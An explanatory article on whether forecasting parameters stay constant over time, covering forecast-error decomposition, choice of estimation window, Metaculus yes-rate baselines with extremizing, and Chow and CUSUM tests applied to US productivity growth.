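# Stationarity of model parameters in out-of-sample forecasting: when estimates from past data hold in a later period

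## What it means to carry a parameter from past data into a forecast

Stationarity of a parameter, also called parameter constancy, is the assumption that a number in a forecasting model has the same true value in the past data and in the forecast period. Almost every statistical forecast depends on it. Insurers set next year's premiums from past claims, engineers size levees from past floods, and central banks project inflation from relations measured over earlier decades. If the true value changes, forecasts can miss in the same direction for years, and collecting more data from the old period will not help. Much of the theory comes from econometrics, the branch of economics that fits statistical models to economic data, but the basic problem is not specific to economics.

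A commuter times 100 trips to work, gets an average of 40 minutes, and plans next month around that figure. The *parameter* is the true average journey time under the conditions that produced those trips, which nobody observes directly. The 40 minutes is an *estimate* of it, and another 100 trips would have given a slightly different one. Next month is the *target period*, and *parameter constancy* means that the true average is the same then as it was during the 100 trips. If the city permanently closes a lane on the route, the true average jumps. Statisticians call a lasting change at a particular date a *structural break*. If traffic gets a little heavier every month, the parameter shows *drift*, a gradual change with no single date. One very slow trip is not evidence of either, because individual trips can vary widely while the true average stays the same.

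The same terms apply to a base rate (the share of cases in which something happens), a slope (how much one variable changes with another) and a growth rate.

### A constant parameter in a series that never settles

The word "stationarity" more often describes a whole series of observations, and a series can lack it while every parameter behind the series stays put. A series is stationary when its mean and variance stay the same over time and the correlation between two observations depends only on how far apart they are. The commuter's trip times may well qualify. A random walk does not. In a random walk each value equals the previous value plus a fixed step δ and a random shock ε:

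y(t) = y(t−1) + δ + ε(t)

MATILDA's *Random walk*, a teaching page from Utrecht University, plots three such series with identical shocks and steps of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If δ = 0.2, the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, and the series starts at zero, then after 100 steps the expected value is 20 and the standard deviation around it is 10. After 400 steps they are 80 and 20. Mean and variance both grow without limit, so the average of past levels is useless as a forecast. But δ and the size of the shocks stay constant, so a forecaster can get a sound estimate of δ by averaging past *changes* (100 changes give a standard error of 0.1) and add it to the latest value. Textbooks call δ the "drift" of the walk, but the term does not mean that the parameter itself drifts.

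So a test of whether a series is stationary does not show whether its parameters are constant. Modelling changes instead of levels does not guarantee constant parameters either. If δ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 halfway through the record, the mean of the changes shifts, and the old average overstates the new step. Constancy also depends on how the forecaster writes the model, as the econometrician David Hendry told Ericsson in the interview *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice* (2016). If a price rises 5% a year, its growth rate is constant, but its yearly rise in dollars doubles when the price doubles.

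### Three parts of a forecast error

Suppose the true average over the 100 trips was 41 minutes, so that the estimate of 40 was a minute short. Then the lane closes, the true average rises to 45, and the next trip takes 52. The forecast misses by 12 minutes:

52 − 40 = (45 − 41) + (41 − 40) + (52 − 45) = 4 + 1 + 7

The commuter sees only the total forecast error of 12 minutes. Of that, 4 minutes come from change in the parameter and 1 minute comes from estimation error, the gap between the old true average and the estimate of it. The other 7 minutes are noise, which would have remained even if the commuter had known the new true average exactly.

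Over many forecasts the parts add up as squares. Write D for the change in the parameter, s² for the variance of the noise and n for the number of past observations. The *mean squared forecast error*, the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, then has an expected value of

D² + s²/n + s²

The cross terms drop out because estimation error and noise are independent and both average zero. With D = 4, s = 8 and n = 100, the three terms are 16, 0.64 and 64. Using 10,000 old trips instead of 100 would reduce the 0.64 to 0.0064 but leave the 16 unchanged.

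Forecasters' error bands usually cover s²/n and s² but leave out D². Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, give an example where this omission mattered a great deal. They fitted a model of M1, a narrow measure of the UK money stock, to data from 1964 to mid-1985. An equation for M1 had held steady for almost a decade, but in 1984 interest-bearing checking accounts arrived in the UK. These made M1 cheaper to hold, and the model had no term for their interest rate. Over the next four years, its one-quarter-ahead forecasts predicted falls in real M1 during the fastest rise in its history, and nearly all the outcomes were outside the 95% intervals. Clements and Hendry call this forecast failure, meaning that the forecasts are significantly less accurate than the model's fit to past data would suggest. Forecasts of a volatile series can be poor without failing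 in this sense, because the noise was just as large in the past.

The three-part split simplifies Hendry's taxonomy, which has nine sources of error because each of three ingredients of a model (fixed terms such as averages and trends, predictor variables, and whatever the model leaves unexplained) can suffer from imprecise estimation, wrong specification or change. Some of these sources do much more damage than others. If a forecast equals the average of the variable being forecast plus a slope times the predictor's distance from its own average, a change in the slope does no harm when the predictor is at its average, but a shift in the forecast variable's average enters every forecast in full. Clements and Hendry simulated a two-variable system and changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 standard deviations of the noise, in a combination that left the long-run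 means unchanged. The plotted data looked almost the same as before, whereas shifting the long-run means by three standard deviations changed the plot drastically.

Forecast accuracy, whether poor or steady, is therefore weak evidence about whether a parameter has changed. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows this with small algebraic examples. If a forecaster ignores a predictor with mean zero and always forecasts zero, the expected squared error is the noise variance plus the squared slope times the predictor's variance. With the slope and the noise variance both fixed at 1, for instance, a rise in the predictor's variance from 1 to 4 raises the error from 2 to 5, although no coefficient has changed. The error can also stay at 2 when the slope jumps from 0 to 1, if the predictor's variance is 1 and the noise variance falls from 2 to 1 at the same time.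 Rossi concludes that people who care about forecasts should track accuracy over time rather than test the parameters. That seems right for judging a model, but a forecaster still has to decide which data to estimate from.

### When data from before a break still help

Suppose the lane closed a while ago, and the commuter has n₁ trips from before the closure and n₂ from after it. Dropping the old trips is often a mistake, because an average of a few recent trips is noisy.

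Let the true average shift by D at the closure, let the noise have variance s² on both sides of it, independent from trip to trip, and let the target period share the new average. In the average of all the trips, a share n₁/(n₁+n₂) comes from the old conditions, so that average misses the new true value by that share of D. Its variance is s²/(n₁+n₂). Squared bias plus variance gives an expected squared error of

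all data: (n₁/(n₁+n₂))² D² + s²/(n₁+n₂)

The average of the later trips alone has no bias but a larger variance:

later data only: s²/n₂

Each forecast also suffers the unavoidable s² of the next trip, which cancels from the comparison. All the data win when

(n₁/(n₁+n₂))² D² < s²/n₂ − s²/(n₁+n₂) = s² n₁/(n₂(n₁+n₂))

and multiplying both sides by ((n₁+n₂)/n₁)² leaves

D² < s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two averages. So the forecaster should use all the data rather than only the later data when the true shift is smaller than that standard error.

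With 80 trips before the closure and 20 after it, the threshold is s√(1/80 + 1/20) = 0.25s, which is two minutes for the commuter with s = 8.

| True shift D (s = 1) | Squared error, all 100 trips | Squared error, last 20 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.50 | 0.170 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | 0.650 | 0.050 |

Discarding the old trips when nothing has changed raises the expected squared error by 0.04, the most it can in this example, whereas keeping them through a shift of one standard deviation raises it by 0.60. The loss from keeping them grows with the square of D. For small shifts, though, either mistake adds little error compared with the noise variance of 1 in the trip itself.

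The forecaster can also use only part of the old data. Minimising the same expression over the number of old observations gives a best sample in which they make up a share s²/(2n₂D²), or all the old data if there is too little to reach that share. At D = 0.25, where using all the old data and using none both give a squared error of 0.05, the best sample keeps about 13 of the 80 old trips and lowers the error to 0.04. When the shift is below about 0.18, the best sample keeps all 80. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) proves a more general version for regression models with predictors that are independent of the noise. More pre-break data should be included when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the noise increased at the break, since the old observations are then the more precise ones.

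All of this depends on the true shift, and the forecaster has only an estimate of it. Finding no significant break is poor grounds for using the whole past, because a significance test often misses shifts large enough to matter. At the threshold, the averages before and after the lane closed differ by one standard error in expectation, while a test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96. Such a test would detect the shift only about 17% of the time, even for a commuter who knows exactly when the lane closed (formal break tests often have to search for the date as well). The test would still miss a larger shift of 1.96 standard errors, or 0.49 here, half the time. With a shift of that size, the average of everything has a squared error of 0.16, against 0.05 for the average since the closure.

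In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, putting an estimate of D into the formula generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break, because the date and size of the break were estimated too imprecisely. Other methods for choosing a window avoid estimating D. Every version of the calculation assumes that no new break falls between the last observation and the target period. If one does, neither the recent average nor the long average reflects it.

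### Two meanings of "pooling all history"

A forecaster who claims to pool all history may mean that she uses every observation available on the forecast date and disregards possible breaks. That is a decision about bias and variance, and the one-standard-error rule applies to it. An analyst who is scoring methods on old data may use the same phrase for something else: estimating one number from the whole record and then checking how well it "predicts" each year of that record. Such a number already contains the outcomes that it is supposed to predict. (To add to the confusion, Pesaran and Timmermann use "pooling" for averaging several forecasts that they made from windows of different lengths.)

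For a forecast of next year, the whole record and all the earlier data are the same, which is probably why people confuse the two meanings. They differ only when somebody replays history. In a *pseudo-out-of-sample test*, the analyst replays history by making each forecast from earlier data only and scoring it against what followed. *Look-ahead* means using information in such a test that nobody had when the forecast would have been made.

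Hendry told Ericsson how he learned early on that fitting past data differs from forecasting. As an undergraduate at Aberdeen in 1964, he fitted an equation for UK consumer spending on a mechanical calculator, used the whole-sample estimates to "forecast" the last observation, and came reasonably close. He had chosen the coefficients to make the squared errors small, including the error for that observation, so the close result was no achievement. In late 1967 he used a later model to make real forecasts for the first two quarters of 1968. The Chancellor threatened to raise a sales tax unless people spent less. People responded by spending more, the tax went up, spending fell, and the forecasts failed badly.

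How much the whole-record method understates forecast error depends on the sample. With a constant true average and n observations of variance s², the expected squared gap between the full average and one of its own observations is s²(1 − 1/n). For a new observation, it is s²(1 + 1/n). These two values differ by about 2% at n = 100, but at n = 10 they are 0.9s² and 1.1s². A break in the true average can widen the difference further, because the full average includes later data that carry information about the shift.

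### Which observations go into the estimate

In this example, a replay of ten years of data has reached year 7. The crosses mark the years that each of four schemes uses in its estimate for year 7.

| Scheme | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | **7** | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sample | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x |
| Leave-one-out | x | x | x | x | x | x | | x | x | x |
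| Expanding window | x | x | x | x | x | x | | | | |
| Rolling window, 3 years | | | | x | x | x | | | | |

A *full-sample estimate* uses the whole record. *Leave-one-out* estimation omits the target observation and keeps everything else, including later years. An *expanding window*, also called recursive estimation, uses all the earlier years, so the estimate for year 8 uses years 1 to 7. A *rolling window* uses a fixed number of the most recent years, so a three-year window for year 8 uses years 5 to 7. Of these, only the expanding and rolling windows give *pre-period estimates*, which are made entirely from data that existed before the target period. "Rolling origin" is a separate term for repeating the test from many forecast dates, with either kind of window. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) contrasts this with using a single fixed forecast date.

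In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst predicts each observation from all the others. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) describes it as the limiting case of k-fold cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the data at random into k groups and predicts each group from the rest. Leave-one-out is a sensible check for independent observations under constant conditions, but in a time series it means predicting year 7 using data from years 8, 9 and 10. In *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (2019), Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari warn that the result is too optimistic a measure of forecasting ability, and recommend leaving out later observations as well.

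A random walk shows how leave-one-out cross-validation can overstate forecast accuracy. With known parameters, the best forecast of the next value from the past alone has an expected squared error equal to the variance of one shock. If the following value is also known, using the midpoint of the two neighbours halves the expected squared error. Astronomers meet the same problem when they look for planets in the wobble of a star. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Radial Velocity Analysis Using Leave-one-out Cross-validation* (2026) notes that neighbouring measurements can partly fill in a withheld one, which makes the check less sensitive to the slow variation that a forecaster worried about drift needs to detect.

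Now consider a single break, where the commuter's trip takes exactly 40 minutes in years 1 to 6 and 50 minutes from year 7. For year 7, the expanding window gives 40 and leave-one-out gives 43.3, because leave-one-out includes the three later, slower years in its average. Over years 7 to 10, the mean squared error is 69 for the expanding window and 44 for leave-one-out, so leave-one-out understates the forecast error after the lane closure by about a third. Over years 2 to 6, the later data raise the leave-one-out estimate above 40, giving it a mean squared error of 20, while the expanding window has none. Across all nine years, the two methods have almost the same mean squared error, 31 for leave-one-out and 30 for the expanding window. Leave-one-out therefore doesn't always understate the overall error, but it adds error in years when a real forecaster would have made none and reduces it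 in the years after the parameter changed.

The three-year rolling window also misses year 7 by the full 10 minutes. Its error then falls to 6.7 minutes in year 8, 3.3 in year 9 and zero in year 10, when the expanding window is still off by 6.7 minutes. In noisy data, the rolling window's estimate would have a higher variance, s²/3 compared with s²/9 for an expanding window that averages nine years.

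Neither window prevents look-ahead by itself. Statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP after publishing them, and Rossi points out that the value for December 2000 in a December 2001 file may differ from the one forecasters had at the time. A strict replay needs the figures as they stood on each forecast date. Choosing the window length can also bring in later data. An analyst who picks three years because that length did best over the whole record has used data from year 10.

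## The share of forecasting questions that resolve "yes" on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people put probabilities on future events. Many of its questions are binary, so they resolve "yes" or "no". The share that resolve "yes" is a very simple parameter, one count divided by another. Some forecasters use this share as a baseline when they combine many people's probabilities into one. A baseline from old questions helps with new ones only if the share stays about the same.

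### Log-odds, averages and extremizing

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. For 80%, the odds are 4 and the log-odds are 1.39, and for 20%, they are 1/4 and −1.39. One common way to combine forecasts is to average their log-odds. If two forecasters give 50% and 90%, their odds are 1 and 9, and averaging the log-odds gives odds of 3, or a probability of 75%. The plain average of the probabilities is 70%.

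Either average can be too close to the base rate when the forecasters know different things. Suppose that events of some kind happen 20% of the time, and that two forecasters each have a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. Each moves from odds of 1/4 to odds of 1, so both forecast 50% and the average is 50%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 4 twice, which gives odds of 4, or 80%. Moving the average further from the base rate, here from 50% to 80%, is called *extremizing*. If both forecasters had relied on the same piece of evidence, 50% would have been right.

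As a formula, with every term in log-odds,

combined = baseline + d × (average − baseline)

where d is the extremizing factor. In the example the baseline is −1.39, the average is 0, and d = 2 gives 1.39, which is 80%. The older practice puts the baseline at 50%, where the log-odds are zero, and simply multiplies the average by d. That would leave this average at 50% whatever the value of d.

The formula comes from Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). They looked for the d that does best in the worst case. The forecaster chooses a method, and then an imaginary adversary decides how to spread information among n experts so that the method does as badly as possible. The adversary has to respect one condition, roughly that each additional expert adds less than the one before. The best factor is then

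d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

which is 1 for one expert, 1.29 for two and 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3, about 1.73, for large groups. Most Metaculus questions attract enough people to make d nearly constant. In a set of about 850 questions, 90% had at least 34 forecasters, and at n = 34 the factor is already 1.70.

Neyman and Roughgarden proved their result for estimates of a quantity, with accuracy measured by squared error. The researcher Jaime Sevilla applied it to log-odds, and Neyman warned him that it was unclear what "baseline" would mean for log-odds. In the proof, the baseline is the expectation that all the experts share before they see any evidence, and it is assumed to be known. Nobody knows it on Metaculus, so Sevilla used the share of questions that resolve "yes".

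### Sevilla's test on 899 questions

In late 2021 Sevilla tried the formula on 899 resolved binary questions. He compared methods by their *Brier score*, the mean squared forecast error when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Average log-odds, no extremizing | 0.116 |
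| Extremized from a baseline of 50% | 0.111 |
| Extremized from a baseline of 35.7% | 0.106 |

The three averages give more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, they score 0.130, 0.126 and 0.120. Either way, extremizing from 50% improves the score by about 0.005, and moving the baseline to 35.7% improves it by about another 0.005. Metaculus's algorithm, which also weights users by their track record, scored 0.111 on the 774 questions where it had made a prediction.

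The 35.7% baseline is the yes-rate of the same 899 questions it is used to predict, a full-sample estimate that nobody had while the questions were open. Sevilla wrote that using it was "in a sense cheating". The overfitting is very mild, because one question out of 899 hardly affects the baseline. Whether the yes-rate changed over time matters more. If it did, a forecaster partway through the record would have used a different number, and a forecaster today should perhaps use yet another.

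The improved score cannot answer that. Rearranged, the formula is

combined = d × average − (d − 1) × baseline

so for a fixed d the baseline only adds a constant. Moving it from 50% to 35.7% raises the log-odds of every forecast by 0.43, which multiplies all the odds by about 1.5. Sevilla's result shows that, after extremizing from 50%, a uniform upward shift of this size made the 899 forecasts better on the whole. It would be compatible with a yes-rate that stayed at 36% throughout, or with one that rose from 30% to 45%.

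An upward shift is also a slightly odd correction for Metaculus users, because another forecaster, who writes as Simon M, had found that they tended to give "yes" too much probability. The shift was probably needed because most averages were below 50%, so extremizing from 50% pushed most of them down too far.

### Two checks for a constant yes-rate

Sevilla recommended a historical baseline only where there is good evidence that the yes-rate is roughly constant, and he believed Metaculus met this condition. He supported this belief with two calculations on 995 resolved questions, but called them weak evidence.

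The first was a bootstrap. He drew 995 questions at random from the list, allowing repeats, computed the yes-rate of the draw, and did this 100,000 times. The middle 90% of the results ran from 33.2% to 38.4%. This interval measures the estimation error in an average of 995 outcomes, but it does not show whether those outcomes share one true rate, because the bootstrap ignores the order of the questions and would miss any change over time. If the roughly 640 noes had all come first and the roughly 355 yeses afterwards, the interval would have been the same.

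For the second calculation, Sevilla kept the questions in order and calculated the yes-rate for the first question, the first two, the first three and so on up to all 995. Of these running shares, 90% fell between 27.5% and 37.3%, and the median was 30.7%. This narrow range is weak evidence that the yes-rate was stable, because a running share averages each new question with all the earlier ones. If the first 800 questions resolved "yes" at a rate of 31% and the next 195 at 54%, the running share would end at only 35.5%.

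The running share ends at 35.7%, five points above its median of 30.7%, so later questions must have resolved "yes" more often than earlier ones. Half of the running shares were at or below the median, so at least one of those came at question 498 or later, and the questions after it must have resolved "yes" at a rate of 40.7% or more. Suppose the first 500 questions resolved "yes" at 31%. They would account for 155 of the 355 yeses, leaving 200 for the other 495 questions, a rate of about 40%. The gap between the halves would then be about 3.1 standard errors.

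A difference of three standard errors is weaker evidence when one picks the dividing point after seeing the data. Even allowing for that, independent questions with a constant yes-rate would produce a sequence this lopsided only about 1% of the time. Metaculus questions are not independent, since one event can decide several of them, so the probability of getting such a sequence by chance is somewhat higher than 1%. The running share is still evidence against a constant rate, although Sevilla had counted it as evidence for one.

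### The spring of 2020

Aguirre had noticed a change well before Sevilla's test. In a 10 July message on Metaculus's Discord channel, he wrote that by his rough count 54% of binary questions had resolved "yes" since 1 March, and 62% of those on the Pandemic site, compared with a historical average of about 30%. The figures have circulated through a forum comment that quotes the message without giving the year. It was almost certainly 2020, when Metaculus was running a separate section for pandemic questions. Lawsen (2020) mentioned that section on 26 July in *What questions would you like to see forecasts on from the Metaculus community?*

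Aguirre did not say how many questions he had counted, but a small sample would be enough to tell 54% from a true rate of 30%. With 30 independent questions, the standard error would be about 8 points, so 54% would be nearly three standard errors above 30%. The bigger doubt is whether the questions were independent, because a single fast-growing epidemic can make dozens of questions about case counts and closures resolve "yes" together.

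Timing could also have inflated the figure. A question about whether something will happen by the end of the year can resolve "yes" on the day it happens, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Suppose ten such questions open on 1 March, and three of the events happen by July. A count in July would include only three resolved questions, all of them "yes", even if the final share turns out to be 30%. This affects a historical average less, because most of the older questions have reached their deadlines. The rise from 30% to 54% is therefore probably partly a real change and partly an artefact of counting after four months, and the rough count gives no way to separate the two.

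Even a perfectly measured yes-rate depends on what people choose to ask and how they word it. In January 2025 Metaculus asked whether the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic would *fail* to publish anything on its news page before April. The question resolved "no". If it had asked whether the company would publish something, the same facts would have resolved it "yes". The question writers also changed. In 2020 users submitted the questions, as Lawsen explained, but by 2026 Metaculus's own question writers were producing sets for its tournaments between humans and bots. There is no particular reason to expect the same yes-rate from both groups.

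There is little evidence for recent years. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 82 forecasters gave a probability that "a question of unknown nature" would resolve positive, and they settled at 47%, well above 36%. The question resolved "no", but a single outcome is uninformative about the rate. In one public data set of Metaculus questions, eight of the first fifteen (53%) resolved "yes". All fifteen resolved in January or February 2025, and several were about who would attend or advertise at the Super Bowl. The standard error is about 13 points, so 53% is compatible with both a rate of 36% and Aguirre's 54%.

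### A baseline from earlier questions only

In April 2023, Vasco Grilo ran a test closer to what a forecaster could have done at the time. He gave each of 1,372 resolved binary questions a probability based on how earlier questions in at least one of the same categories had resolved. He used only outcomes available on the day Metaculus published the question, so these are pre-period estimates. They scored 0.247, barely better than always saying 50%. The Metaculus community scored 0.127 on a slightly larger set.

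Sevilla's constant forecast scored 0.230 and Grilo's forecasts scored 0.247, but the difference can't be attributed to the lack of hindsight alone, because the two scores come from different questions. On a set of questions with a yes-rate of p, the best constant forecast is p, which scores p(1 − p). That is 0.230 for a rate of 35.7%, 0.240 for 40% and 0.247 for 44.5%. So Grilo's score could be that of the best constant forecast on questions with a yes-rate of 44.5%, or that of forecasts that missed a yes-rate of 35.7% by 13 points on average. Grilo's forecasts also differed between categories, some of which had few earlier questions, and this adds estimation error that a single rate for the whole site doesn't have.

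Brier scores from Metaculus are hard to compare even when they are meant to measure the same thing. A reader of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* tried to reproduce the community's overall score of 0.126 from the site's track-record page, filtered to roughly the same period, and got 0.092. That difference is twice the gap between Grilo's and Sevilla's figures. A cleaner test would apply Sevilla's formula to one fixed set of questions, once with the final yes-rate as the baseline and once with the rate known on each forecast date.

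Grilo also tried moving each base rate steadily towards 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer, over the life of the question. The score worsened to 0.291. He called this unprincipled extremizing, a fair description because extremizing an average makes sense when it combines forecasts from several people with separate evidence, and a base rate contains no such evidence.

### What a wrong baseline costs

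The table shows what the formula does to an average forecast, with d = 1.73, for four different baselines.

| Average forecast | Baseline 30% | Baseline 35.7% | Baseline 50% | Baseline 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 30% | 30% | 26% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 50% | 47% |
| 70% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

A higher baseline lowers the combined forecast because the formula moves the forecasters' average further from the baseline. If similar events usually happen 30% of the time, an average of 50% means that the forecasters have found reasons to go higher, so the formula raises the forecast above 50%. With a baseline of 54%, the same average means that they have found reasons to go lower, and the formula reduces the forecast to below 50%.

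The baseline matters most when the average is near 50%. At an average of exactly 50%, a forecaster who uses a baseline of 35.7% when the right one is 54% ends up at 61% instead of 47%. If 47% is the correct probability, this mistake adds 0.018 to the expected Brier score, more than three times what Sevilla gained per question by moving the baseline from 50% to 35.7%. At averages of 10% or 90%, the same mistake changes the forecast by about one percentage point. Using 35.7% when the true rate is 30% adds only about 0.002 to the expected score at an average of 50%.

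A platform-wide yes-rate may be a poor estimate of where forecasters start. Someone forecasting a question about a Super Bowl advert probably doesn't start from the share of all Metaculus questions that resolve "yes". One reader of Sevilla's work suggested taking the baseline from earlier forecasts on the same question, so that the formula would amplify only what people had learned since. That would remove the need for a constant yes-rate, but it only works for questions that have been open for a while or that Metaculus has asked before.

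### The extremizing factor as a second parameter

The formula uses two numbers, the baseline and d. Before Neyman and Roughgarden's result, people usually estimated d from past forecasts. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, built a one-parameter method of this kind that beat several widely used alternatives when tested on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The best factors that Sevilla quotes from their work range widely, from 1.161 to 3.921. With a baseline of 50%, the lower factor turns an average of 80% into 83%, and the higher one turns it into 99.6%.

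Sevilla objected that choosing the extremizing factor d in hindsight risks fitting noise. Simon M, arguing with him in 2021, worried more that the right d had changed. By Metaculus's measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. Underconfident forecasters give probabilities too close to 50%, and extremizing corrects that. Using a d estimated from the whole record would therefore correct for underconfidence that had mostly disappeared. Simon M pointed out that some value of d will always improve a set of past forecasts unless they were already perfectly calibrated, and advised against extremizing the community's future forecasts.

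A first attempt with a larger factor had done slightly worse than no extremizing, but a factor of 1.5 did better on recent questions, and again on the latest 330. Sevilla argued that a community's confidence should change gradually, so the last 100 resolved questions should be a fair guide to the next 100. This was a proposal to use a rolling window, as described in the previous section. He gave the resulting forecast about a 70% chance of beating the plain average over the next 100 questions.

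Simon M ran the procedure on past data, choosing d from the previous 100 questions each time and applying it to what came next. Over the last 200 or so questions, the extremized forecasts did slightly better than the plain average of log-odds and the median, but the lines on the chart were hard to tell apart. Simon M offered to bet against Sevilla's 70%. The test was a proper pseudo-out-of-sample one, so it carries more weight than scores from factors chosen in hindsight, and on this evidence extremizing did no harm but helped very little. But 100 questions are not many for estimating a crowd's calibration. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* looked at 64 binary questions about AI and found too little evidence to say whether the community was well calibrated on them.

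Neyman and Roughgarden's factor depends only on the number of forecasters, so it doesn't have to be estimated from past questions. Sevilla found that attractive, and the formula with d from theory and a baseline of 50% did as well on the 899 questions as a factor of 1.55 that he had tuned to those questions. That supports using it, but both results pool questions from before and after 2020, and much of the gain may come from the earlier years, when forecasts were underconfident. The factor can also be wrong for a given crowd. Its worst-case guarantee depends on a condition about how information is spread among forecasters, and Metaculus forecasters can see what others have predicted. Simon M thought that extremizing makes less sense for public forecasts, since people who read each other's numbers already share much of their information. In the two-forecaster example, that sharing would move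 the right d from 2 towards 1.

More recent work on forecasting bots estimates both numbers together. *Platt scaling*, also called logistic recalibration, replaces each forecast's log-odds x with a + bx and estimates a and b from questions that have already resolved. Sevilla's formula has the same form, with b = d and a = −(d − 1) × baseline, so a change in the yes-rate or in the crowd's confidence would make either method less accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on binary questions from two quarterly tournaments. It also describes a bot that scored 0.0999 on 177 old Metaculus questions, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling brought the bot's score to 0.0934, better than the crowd's, but the crowd's forecasts had not been rescaled. An informal check on a different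 set of questions did not reproduce the bot's result. Leaked information about the outcomes may have helped the bot on the first set, so the failure to reproduce its result can't be attributed to a and b alone.

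## US labour productivity growth and the tests for a changed parameter

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Its trend growth rate, meaning the average once booms, recessions and measurement errors have cancelled out, is a parameter that governments use in long-range forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, prepares ten-year budget projections for the US Congress. Total output equals hours worked times output per hour, so the office's projections of tax revenue depend on the productivity trend it assumes. At 1.5% a year, output per hour rises by 16% in ten years. At 2.3% it rises by 26%, which makes the economy 8% larger than it would be at 1.5% for the same hours of work.

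US output per hour in nonfarm business, which covers most of the private economy outside farming, grew 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and has grown 2.3% a year since, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2%, but growth has rarely stayed close to it for long. Mohr's *The Long-Term Structure of Production, Factor Demand, and Factor Productivity* (1980) gives private-sector trends of 3.2% a year for 1947–66 and 2.4% for 1966–73. Growth fell to roughly 1.5% after 1973, recovered to about 3% in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. A forecaster who extended Mohr's 1947–73 trend of 3.1% a year for another 20 years would have overestimated output per hour in 1993 by more than a third.

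These periods are easier to see in a list of averages than in the quarterly data. In 2026 the annualised growth rate was 0.8% in the first quarter, by the first estimate, and 4.9% in the third. Economists have often announced a new trend without checking whether noise of this size could explain it. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) mentions a study of the US "explosion" in productivity growth whose discussants complained that it gave no measure of uncertainty. Tests for a changed parameter have existed since at least 1960, and they differ mainly in how much the user must know about the change beforehand.

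### A break at a date fixed in advance

Take eight invented years of growth, in percent: 3, 4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 0, 1. Suppose that a law passed at the end of year 4 gives someone a reason to suspect a break there. Gregory Chow's test compares the fit of a model that has the same coefficients throughout with the fit of one that has separate coefficients before and after the date. With SSE for the sum of squared residuals, k for the number of coefficients and n for the number of observations,

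F = [(SSE without break − SSE with break) / k] ÷ [SSE with break / (n − 2k)]

The only coefficient in this example is the average. A single average of 2 gives an SSE of 12, and separate averages of 3 and 1 give an SSE of 4, so F is (12 − 4) ÷ (4/6) = 12. This exceeds 5.99, the 5% critical value with so few observations, so the test rejects a constant average.

In a long record the critical value falls to 3.84, which is 1.96 squared, because when the average is the only coefficient, F is the square of the difference between the two averages divided by the square of the standard error of that difference. Old data stop helping a forecast once the true shift reaches one standard error, which is much smaller than the observed difference of 1.96 standard errors that the test requires. The formula assumes that the noise has the same variance before and after the date. *Structural Breaks* (2012),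 a set of lectures by the econometrician Bruce Hansen, recommends a variant called the Wald test, which allows the variance to differ.

The date has to come from outside the data. Someone who suspected a break after year 2 would get an F of 6, just enough to reject, although the growth rate falls two years later. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result at a chosen date may reflect a change at some other date.

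Chow also had a test for cases where the later period is too short to estimate the coefficients again. The user estimates the model from the first n₁ observations only, forecasts the next n₂, and checks whether the errors are too large:

F = [(SSE all − SSE first) / n₂] ÷ [SSE first / (n₁ − k)]

The first four years have an average of 3 and an SSE of 2. Year 5 is 1, two points below the forecast, and the SSE for all five years is 5.2. F is 3.2 ÷ (2/3) = 4.8, below the critical value of 10.1, so the predictive test does not reject the hypothesis of no change. It does not reject it for years 5 to 8 together either, since F is (10/4) ÷ (2/3) = 3.75 and the critical value is 9.1. The ordinary Chow test rejects on the same eight numbers because it tests only for a common shift in the average. The predictive test covers any pattern of unusually large errors, including a rise in the noise with no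 shift in the average, so it needs stronger evidence to reject.

### Tests that do not need a date

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test can be used when nobody has a break date in mind, which is often the case. It uses the residuals from a single estimate for the whole record. In the invented series these are 1, 2, 0, 1, −1, 0, −2 and −1, and their running sum is 1, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 1, 0. While the parameter is constant, positive and negative residuals tend to offset each other. A break produces a long run of residuals with one sign followed by a long run with the other, so the absolute value of the sum peaks near the break. The test statistic is the highest absolute value of the sum, divided by the product of the standard deviation of the residuals and the square root of n. Here it is 4/3.46, or 1.15, which is below the 5% critical value of 1.36.

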